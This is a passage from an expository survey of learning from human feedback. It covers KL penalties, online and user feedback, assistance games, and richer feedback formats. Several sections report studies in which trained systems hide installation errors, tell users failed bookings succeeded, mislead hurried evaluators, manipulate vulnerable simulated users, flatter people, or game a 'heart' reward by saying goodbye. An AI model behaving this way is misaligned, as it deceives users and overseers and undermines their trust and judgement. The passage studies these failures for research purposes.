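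| KL weight λ | Share of the top answer | Chance that two outputs are the same |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 76% |

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* used the KL penalty partly to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. Without the penalty, a policy that always repeats one top-scoring answer earns as much reward as any other.

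Win rates do not reveal this loss of variety, because annotators see only one or a few outputs at a time. In the summarisation project, the final evaluations ran every model at its most predictable setting, so variety could not have affected the results. Repeating the best answer is what a user needs when asking about a drug dose, but it is less useful in brainstorming, which made up 11% of the customer requests that Ouyang and colleagues sampled for training their reward model. Annotators can reward variety when one user asks for ten ideas in a single answer, but not when ten users each ask for one idea and all get the same one.

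## What is gained by continuing to ask people as the model learns?

Researchers use "online" for two kinds of training. In the first, which Swamy and colleagues tested, a reward model fitted to old comparisons judges the policy's new outputs. In the second, developers ask people during training to judge the policy's current outputs. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses the word in the second sense. Projects that would prefer the second kind often settle for the first because new human judgements are expensive. Open-source groups usually can't afford to keep collecting them, so Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published a recipe for online RLHF that uses a preference model in place of people.

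### Robots, video games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues kept asking people to compare clips while the agent trained, and updated the reward model on all the comparisons so far. They asked most often at the beginning. Once the agent's experience had doubled, people answered about half as many questions per hour.

Most of the tasks had a known score, which the team hid from the agent and used to measure success. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. With 1,400 computer-generated comparisons, which always favoured the clip with the higher score, the agents did slightly better than with the score itself. The team suspects this is because the learned reward is also high for behaviour that usually comes just before success. For one robot, human comparisons worked better than computer-generated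 ones, apparently because the team had told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. The agents learned a good deal on most games but often scored lower than agents trained on the real score. The agents trained on human feedback did better in the racing game Enduro, because an agent that explores at random seldom passes another car, while people rewarded any progress towards passing one. In Q*bert the agent never got beyond the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

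Members of the team taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, a task that had no score. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time. They taught another robot to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons.

They then tested what happens when comparisons are collected only at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised this part behaved strangely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Human error can't explain the result, because the comparisons were computer-generated and always matched the real score.

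Continuing to ask people helps because the policy, as it learns, starts to behave in ways nobody has judged. Suppose a beginner at Pong wins a point in one clip out of 1,000, and a half-trained player in one out of 20. If people make 500 comparisons at the start, they see 1,000 clips, and about one shows a point won. If they make the same number later, about 50 do. Early clips provide plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but almost none that scoring is good, and comparing more of them would be a slow way to fill that gap.

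### Refreshing the comparisons for a chatbot

Language models have a similar problem. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the first reward model learns from outputs of the initial policy, few of which are very good, so its scores become less reliable as the policy improves.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dealt with this by repeating the process. They trained the best policy they could, had crowd workers compare its answers, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. Because RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, they collected comparisons of answers from several versions of the policy at once.

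Their refreshed model was clearly better than one trained on the original data, but it also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. They therefore ran a controlled test, training one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of the early models' answers and another on an equally large mixture, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the early models, the early models with a reward model picking the best of several answers, and the RLHF policies. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second policy. The test doesn't separate the last two sources, so some of the benefit may have come from comparing better answers, whether or not the policy in training had written them.

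Asking people for new comparisons as the model learns has diminishing returns, because good answers are harder to tell apart. The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons from the first source, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

New comparisons also don't help if people are answering the wrong question. Some of Bai and colleagues' early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. For the harmlessness data, crowd workers had picked the *more* harmful of two answers, which made it easier to find the model's weaknesses. The model could learn from these labels what to avoid, but not how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. The team planned to ask workers to pick the best reply instead.

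### Which comparisons to ask for

If developers can keep asking, they can choose each question based on earlier answers, and in principle they then need far fewer questions. Suppose a person's ideal answer length is one of 1,024 values, and each comparison shows, without error, whether the ideal lies above or below some point. Ten questions that each halve the remaining range will find it. Choosing the points at random would take about 1,500 questions on average, because the questions have to include the points immediately on either side of the ideal.

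Real comparisons contain errors, and nobody knows exactly which question would halve the possibilities, so Christiano and colleagues used a rough substitute. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons, considered ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the three predictions differed most. If all three models predict a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first clip, the clips may be equally good. If they predict 10%, 50% and 90%, at least two are wrong, and a label should help.

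On some tasks this selection did worse than choosing pairs at random. The team calls it a crude approximation and left a better method, choosing questions by how useful the answers would be, to later work. There was also little money to save, since the team estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Selection matters more when a judgement takes an expert half an hour, but these experiments don't show how much it would save in that case.

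### Learning from the people who use the system

A deployed chatbot gets reactions from its users every day at almost no cost. Users know what they wanted, which a paid annotator has to guess, and they may find out later whether the advice worked. But they follow no guidelines and usually see one answer instead of two. They respond only when they choose to, and some try to provoke bad behaviour.

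Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used as feedback the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The team trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart, using a million replies, a tenth of which had one. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. This correlation may exist because people who already liked the chatbot did both.

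The reward model was good at forecasting. Across ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had trained to earn hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The team then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
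|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Many users give a heart when they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained most strongly on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had not finished talking. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

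This differs from the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, in which the learned score rises while the real one falls. Here the real count of hearts also rose, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Asking users again would not have corrected the reward model, because its predictions of hearts were mostly accurate. The problem was that hearts measure warmth better than usefulness. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. Han and colleagues limited the damage by lowering the weight on hearts, and they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer is also very helpful. The GPT-4o update, which added thumbs-up ratings to the reward, carried a similar risk.

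Users' written replies contain more information than a heart reaction does. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort the messages in a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Praise made up 1.3% of users' messages. In another 26.5%, users tried a request again and added some feedback, such as a correction or a call for more detail.

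Their first method turns such a message into a comparison. A model rewrites its answer using the feedback, and training with DPO then favours the rewrite over the original. The model also receives a short description of the user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations. For requests without a follow-up, the second method has the model write 64 answers, and an existing reward model, given the same description, picks the best and the worst.

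An AI judge compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's original answers. The starting model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, won 32.5% of the time, and training on rewrites raised this to 52.0%. Training on rewrites made without the user's feedback raised it to 46.3%, so the feedback itself accounts for less than a third of the gain. In a study with ten people, participants preferred the trained models' answers to the starting model's over 70% of the time.

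Two features make it hard to tell how much the model learned from users. The team replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's but kept the users' messages, so complaints in the training data were originally about different answers. They also discarded any rewrite that the existing reward model scored below the original. Without filtering for quality, the gain fell from 23.4 points to 2.5, which suggests that raw user feedback is very noisy. The model also learned from stored conversations rather than from people's reactions to its latest answers. Jin and colleagues expect a continuous loop to bring major gains but didn't test one.

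Other results are also mixed. Liu, Zhang and Choi found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) that using the content of users' feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot trained to be engaging. Its developers tried many signals from users in production and kept two: whether the user continues the conversation and whether they give a thumbs-up. The developers used these only to select training examples, and consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

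Edits should be more informative than reactions, because a user who changes "thirty tablets" to "three tablets" gives a better answer and shows where the mistake was. Developers could treat the two versions as a comparison, but Pukdee and colleagues warn that a single score may not fit such pairs. An edit may also reflect something the model could not have known, such as a change of plan.

### Asking as part of the task

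In all these methods, people's feedback changes the model for later conversations. An assistant could also use what a person does to work out what they want now. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward,

R(s, h, m; θ),

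where s is the situation, h is the human's action, m is the machine's action and θ is the human's goal. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. It doesn't have to settle on one goal before it starts to help.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a long report. The assistant estimates a 60% chance that she wants one paragraph for herself and a 40% chance that she wants two pages for colleagues. The right version is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth nothing, and having to answer a question subtracts 1. Writing the paragraph immediately has an expected value of 6, while asking first gives 10 − 1 = 9. If the assistant gives the more likely version a probability of p, guessing has an expected value of 10p, so it should ask when p is below 90% and otherwise write that version without asking.

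Ordinary RLHF may not teach this, because annotators usually compare single replies. If 60% of annotators want the paragraph, most of them will probably choose it over a question, whose benefit only appears one turn later. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of training on single-turn ratings in *AssistanceZero*.

An assistant that learns as it works can also postpone its questions. Both summaries need the same figures from the report, so if the user is in a meeting, the assistant can collect the figures first and ask when she comes back. If neither summary has charts, it never needs to ask which charts she likes. A system that first learns a reward and then maximises it has to ask all its questions before it starts work, when it doesn't yet know which will matter. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites Shah and colleagues for the point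 that an assistant that learns while it helps can reduce the uncertainty that affects its decisions.

People have a reason to teach in such a game. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she makes what she likes best, two staples, the robot makes 90 more, and the total value is 92 × 0.51 = 46.9. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each. The total is then 51, about 4 more, even though the two items she made are worth 0.02 less to her.

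So a robot that assumes people always do what is immediately best for them can misread someone who is trying to teach it. In this example the loss is small on average. If all values of θ are equally likely, the total is 51.5 when the robot ignores what she makes, 69 when it learns from her natural choice, and 69.3 when she teaches, so nearly all of the gain comes from watching her at all.

RLHF is a narrow case of the same game. Christiano and colleagues point out that their method fits it, with a human who can only state preferences.

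### A building assistant in Minecraft

Until recently, assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In their game, a person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct change to a block earns one point, and each incorrect change loses one.

PPO, the usual algorithm in RLHF, failed at this. The assistant had to use the same noisy reward to learn both how to guess the plan and how to act on its guess. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two problems. One part of its network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. A search program uses both predictions to look ahead, much as a chess program does.

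With a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated an expert human helper built 3% and saved only about four actions. In a study with real players, AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. The players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, when a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

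The study does not show that assistance games work better than RLHF, because the team had no full RLHF system to compare with. They thought annotators would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left. The training program also had the plan for each house, so the assistant always received the correct reward. For a chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues propose that one language model play a user with a written task while another judges whether the assistant has completed it. The judge would be given the task, so fooling the simulated user would earn no reward. But the judge's score would still come from a learned model, so overoptimisation would remain a risk.

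### The cost of planning and the model of the person

An ideal assistant has to plan over everything the person might want and everything it might learn by acting or asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is much easier than the general two-player problem with private information, since the robot only needs to track the situation and its probabilities for θ, but it is still very hard. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers full planning too slow for an assistant that must respond in real time, and gives an exact solution for tasks in which a single step can remove the uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games that the two players repeat many times.

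Faster computers will help with planning, but not with a wrong model of the person. Suppose that the assistant is 90% sure the user wants the one-paragraph summary, and she then makes a remark that seems to ask for detail. If such remarks are misleading 30% of the time, the chance that she wants the paragraph is still

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%.

An assistant that takes every remark at face value would write the two pages and usually be wrong. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which options were good for them, and found that an assistant whose model of them ignored this could leave them worse off than if they had acted alone. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even a slightly wrong estimate of someone's goal can make an assistant harmful, and proposes a way to help people without estimating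 their goals.

In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human player. Models trained only to maximise the reward finished houses far faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Models that only imitated people predicted actions well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The team chose a model that combined imitation with planning and built at about the speed of real players. The human data came from five people building houses in 18 sessions. That was enough for one kind of task, but a general assistant would need a model of how very different people ask for help, make mistakes and change their minds.

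Assistance games in this form also assume that the goal θ stays fixed. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) examines agents whose goal depends on the answers they receive. In one example, an agent must ask a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. By default it asks its mother, who always says "banker". The agent still walks over to ask her, because banking becomes its goal only when she answers, and the detour lowers its total reward from 9.9 to 9.5. An agent that treated her answer as evidence about an already settled goal would skip the question. If the father would say "doctor", an agent whose goal depends on the answer can also choose its career goal by choosing which parent to ask.

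## Can training on approval mislead or change the people who give it?

A system trained on people's approval could influence the feedback it receives by choosing whom to ask, affecting what people see of its work, or changing what they want. The usual methods assume that people judge what the system actually did and that their preferences stay the same.

### Judging the work by its log

Someone who asks an AI agent to install software usually sees a log of the work, not the work itself. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models feedback from such a person. She sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to choose whichever attempt she believes went better, with the usual logistic noise. Ordinary RLHF treats her choice as a judgement of what happened. With enough comparisons, it learns an apparent value, which is the average value of everything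 she thinks might have happened given what she saw.

Here is a simplified version of their main example. An agent's attempt to install a program fails half the time. A working program is worth 6 to the user, a failure with an error message −1, and doing nothing 0. A failure with the error message hidden is worth −4, because she finds out later, when it is harder to fix. Hidden failures and doing nothing both leave an empty log. When she sees one, she thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent did nothing, so she values it at 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

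| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.4 |
| Installs and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1.0 | 2.8 |

Training on her choices favours hiding errors. If she put the chance of a hidden failure above 25%, an empty log would look worse to her than an error message, and training would favour showing errors. Her 10% estimate may have been accurate for the agent before training. After training, every empty log means a hidden failure, but she has not updated her estimate. Lang and colleagues point out that a perfectly rational user who knew exactly how the current agent behaves would not overrate it on average, though they consider that case unrealistic.

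This failure is called deceptive inflation. The trained policy looks better than the truly best policy, and people overestimate it more. The average overestimate here rises from 0 to 1.8. The word "deceptive" refers to the effect on people's beliefs and implies no intention.

The other failure is overjustification, in which a policy corrects people's underestimates of its work at the expense of the work itself. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much he did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Suppose an agent's software installation always works and normally leaves the log empty. The installation is worth 6 to the user, or 5 if the agent also prints a long log, which she would rather not see. If she sees an empty log, she thinks there is a 60% chance that the installation succeeded and a 40% chance that the agent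 did nothing, which is worth 0. The quiet installation therefore looks worth only 3.6 to her, and training favours the long log, although it is worse. If she thought an empty log meant a more than 83% chance of success, training would no longer favour the long log, but the agent would earn just as much approval by installing nothing.

If the same events always produce the same observations, at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not the best one. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true one, so this difference grows. The overestimate must therefore have risen, which is deceptive inflation, or the underestimate must have fallen, which is overjustification, or both. The result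 also covers DPO.

### Allowing for what people believe

A developer who knew the user's beliefs could sometimes correct for them. In the first example, the user's choices show that she values an empty log at −0.4. If other comparisons clearly show her that the agent did nothing, an outcome worth 0, then a hidden failure must be worth −0.4/0.1 = −4, and training on that value favours showing errors. Without those comparisons, her choices would fit equally well with valuing a hidden failure at 5 and doing nothing at −1, since 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−1) is also −0.4.

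The general condition has the same form. Let G list the true return of every possible course of events, and let B be the table of probabilities that the person assigns to them after each observation. Her choices determine only the product BG, up to an added constant. Consider all the return functions that can be built by adding up rewards for individual states. Her choices determine G, again up to a constant, exactly when zero is the only one of these functions that gives zero when multiplied by B. Lang and colleagues show that the long-log example meets this condition and the hidden-error example does not.

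In four small simulations, a learner that knew the beliefs found the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. The team attributes one of the three successes to luck, because the choices had left the return ambiguous. They also prove that when the condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. Larger errors in these beliefs can bring the problem back. If the developer thought that the user suspected a hidden failure 20% of the time, the inferred value would be −2, which is still low enough to favour showing errors. At 50%, it would be −0.8, which would again favour hiding them.

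People don't assign probabilities to every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a belief as a list of features and how strongly the person thinks each is present. They cite an early experiment in which people watching a video sometimes praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A learning algorithm with a model of these people's beliefs could attribute the praise to grasping and correctly learn that grasping is what they want. Lang and Forré's approach also covers people who see everything but cannot judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof that is too hard for them.

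A person's ratings determine the true return if the combinations of features the person believes they see can be scaled and added to produce every combination that can really occur. If evaluators thought every polished report was accurate and every rough one inaccurate, no one could tell from their ratings how much they value accuracy without polish. Developers also don't know which features people use. Lang and Forré show that developers can use a broader set, as long as a linear formula can convert it into the person's own features and the ratings still determine the return. They suggest building such a set from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but have not tried it.

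### Evaluators short of time

People can also misjudge work that is fully in view if they have no time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using models of about seven billion parameters. In one task, the model answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. For the questions, the team trained two policies, one against a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar answers and the other against a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the team rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with simple tests of their own.

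The team then asked 35 experienced readers to judge each answer within three minutes, and ten students who knew Python to judge each program within ten minutes. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts and did not know which outputs came from the trained policy.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
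|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than guessing. They spent at least as long on the trained policy's outputs as on those from before training, so they had not become lazier. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that RLHF raised the share of answers that received top marks to more than 80% but also increased misleading language, such as unverified claims.

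The question-answering results of Wen and colleagues are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. A policy trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

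Chandna and colleagues restored the passages, switched to a newer model that could read them in full, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training with the reward based on Arena votes. When they used the newer model but cut the passages again, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human evaluations. In the programming task, the code had truncated about a third of the problems, which weakens that result, though less than the reading-task result. The original team replied that limited information is part of realistic supervision. That is a fair reason to withhold the passage from the reward model, because hurried people do not read long passages either, but no developer would want to withhold it from the policy. The experiment is better evidence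 about tasks that a model cannot learn to do well than about RLHF in general.

### Preferences that the system can change

So far the user's preferences have stayed fixed and only her beliefs have been wrong. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models preferences that also change, partly in response to what the system does. The value of each action then depends on which version of the person judges it.

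In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates them at +100, and he goes back to his old self if the system stops. Suppose that leaving him alone always counts as 0. Over five steps, the totals are:

| Whose judgement counts | Total if the system always shows them | Best plan |
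|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −500 | Leave him alone |
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | Show them |
| Bob at the end | 500 | Show them |

A system scored at each step by a person's current preferences can gain by making him easier to please, if it has enough time to make up for the approval it loses at first. If it is scored only by his final preferences, his earlier objections don't count, so a single step is enough for it to gain by changing him.

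Following Bob's initial preferences gives the right answer here, but it can also trap people. If Bob had been a believer when the system learned his preferences, the system would have kept him a believer, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

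Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets, and each either permits influence that people may not want or rules out too much. Looking only one step ahead removes the reward for slow manipulation, but it favours clickbait, because people lose trust only later. Using the preferences that people would have had without the system rules out helping them to improve, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist. The most cautious target allows a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as inaction, and in Bob's case only inaction passes that test.

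The numbers alone don't determine which target is right, so somebody has to judge which changes in people's preferences are legitimate. If −100 and +100 described someone who hates exercise until she takes it up, many people would want the system to encourage her to start.

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF for language models to using people's final preferences, because annotators judge an answer after it may have swayed them. This comparison seems weak for a paid annotator who spends a minute on one answer, which may well change their beliefs but is unlikely to change their values. It fits better when a company trains on ratings from people who have used a chatbot for months.

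### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot directly on the approval of simulated users. Language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The team started with a small Llama chatbot that had already been through safety training and repeatedly retrained it on ratings of its latest conversations.

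The conversations covered emotional support, bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. When every simulated user tended to reward harmful answers, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to give them. In the booking task, users could not see when a booking had failed, and the chatbot learned to tell them it had succeeded, much like the agent that hides its errors.

Few real users would reward such answers, so the team lowered the share of users who did to as little as 2% in the emotional-support conversations. The chatbot still learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving the others appropriate advice. The usual RLHF objective allows the same thing, because its ideal policy is worked out separately for each prompt. If vulnerable users are rare, the network has fewer examples to learn from, but the reply that scores best with them hardly changes.

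The simulation made vulnerable users easier to recognise than real people would be, because the text describing them was written to imply that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The results on safeguards are more worrying. Mixing in safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

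### Effects on real people

People seem to reward some answers that are bad for their judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either validated their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who received validation rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

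Yet people across the experiments rated the validating replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were more willing to use it again. Telling them that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence. Training on such ratings introduces a bias towards agreement that strong optimisation can amplify.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from validation and how much from disapproval. They also measured people's intentions after a single exchange, not their later behavior. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people do not always prefer more flattery.

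Cheng and colleagues also gave 11 widely used models 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases. This shows that models commonly endorse behaviour that other people judge to be wrong, but not how much of that tendency comes from training on approval.

Current models can also change people's minds when asked to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views on British policy questions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. After the debaters had practised against the AI, it was still 4.1 points more persuasive. In another experiment, the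 AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity.

Other work both supports and complicates this finding. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but an AI instructed to strengthen those views did not do so. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, however, validation made people surer of themselves, so people may respond differently when the subject is their own conduct.

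Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade, so their results do not show that training on approval has made models manipulate people unasked. Testing that would require training a model on real people's approval and then measuring whether those people's beliefs or preferences had changed, which none of these studies did. However, the AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which suggests that the advantage came from supplying more information faster. Reward models have often favoured longer answers, so training a model to score well on them may make it more persuasive even if nobody intends it.

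## Can richer feedback recover what comparisons lose?

A comparison does not record how much better the chosen answer is, why the annotator chose it or what they overlooked. Developers can ask annotators for some of this information or measure it while they work. But most of the methods below still reduce the extra information to one number, because the policy needs a reward to train on.

### Grades, ties and money

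Annotators often grade their preferences already, for example from "slightly better" to "much better". The developers of Llama 2 tried to use these grades by requiring a larger score gap for a stronger preference, with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 points that they chose by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the boundaries between grades from the data instead. If A scores d points above B, the chance that an annotator prefers A by at least grade k is

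σ(d − tₖ),

where tₖ is the threshold for that grade. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 for "slightly better" and 2 for "much better". At a gap of 2 points, 50% of annotators would call A much better, 32% would call it slightly better, and 18% would call it a tie or prefer B.

On the RewardBench test, a reward model trained this way made 282 errors, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But on 448 new pairs, it predicted the exact grade, out of seven, only 30% of the time, though it came within one grade 73% of the time. Shifting every training label by one grade hardly changed its benchmark results, because the thresholds shifted too. The method therefore learns how people use the words on the scale, which is not quite the same as how strongly they prefer one response to the other.

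Ties are harder to interpret. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a common treatment that counts a tie as half a win for each answer, so the loss is lowest when both scores are equal. Afsharrad and colleagues give ties their own band around zero, but their tie label also covers annotators who are unsure which answer is better. If annotators mark a tie because they missed that one answer recommends a dangerous dose, either method teaches the model that the two answers are about equally good. A separate "I can't tell" option would at least distinguish annotators who are unsure from those who think the answers are equally good.

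Grades also do not show whether an improvement on one prompt matters more than an improvement on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method can always find the best model from comparisons alone. Their proof is simple. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. One model gives safer advice about ibuprofen, and the other gives a better-spelled soup recipe. One developer cares more about the advice and another about the recipe, but they agree on which answer to each prompt is better. Their comparisons would be identical, so any training method would give them the same model, which would be wrong for one of them.

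Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five annotators did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took about 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. A modified version of DPO then fits the gap between the two answers' scores to the amount given.

To test this, the researchers used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. The new method chose the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In a full training run, the two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often. When the researchers weighted each pair by how much people would pay, the new method scored 57% and DPO 53%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, the new method scored 56% and DPO 67%, so it had prioritised larger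 improvements over style.

The annotators didn't actually pay the amounts they offered, and people with more money may offer more for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation to put everyone on the same scale. This corrects for wealth but also removes real differences in how much people care overall.

### What a quick choice reveals

Response times cost almost nothing to record, and people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, explain this with the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person accumulates noisy evidence about two options. They choose A when the total reaches +1 and B when it reaches −1. If A is better by d, the total drifts towards +1 at an average speed of d. A large difference takes it there quickly, while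 with a small one it wanders back and forth. The model gives

chance of choosing A = σ(2d), average time = tanh(d)/d.

| Difference d | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

When the difference between two options grows from 3 to 6, people's choices hardly change, but their average response time halves. Response times are therefore most useful where choices are nearly unanimous. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same kind of model to show that response times can let a reward model adapt to a new person when binary labels alone cannot.

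Sawarni and colleagues simulated the response times in their experiments, while Xing examined real ones from the experiment with tilted bars. Over 31,854 trials, the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds, when both bars were equally close to the target angle, to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. A single choice carried only 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. Even with response times, it would take about 30 trials to gain one bit.

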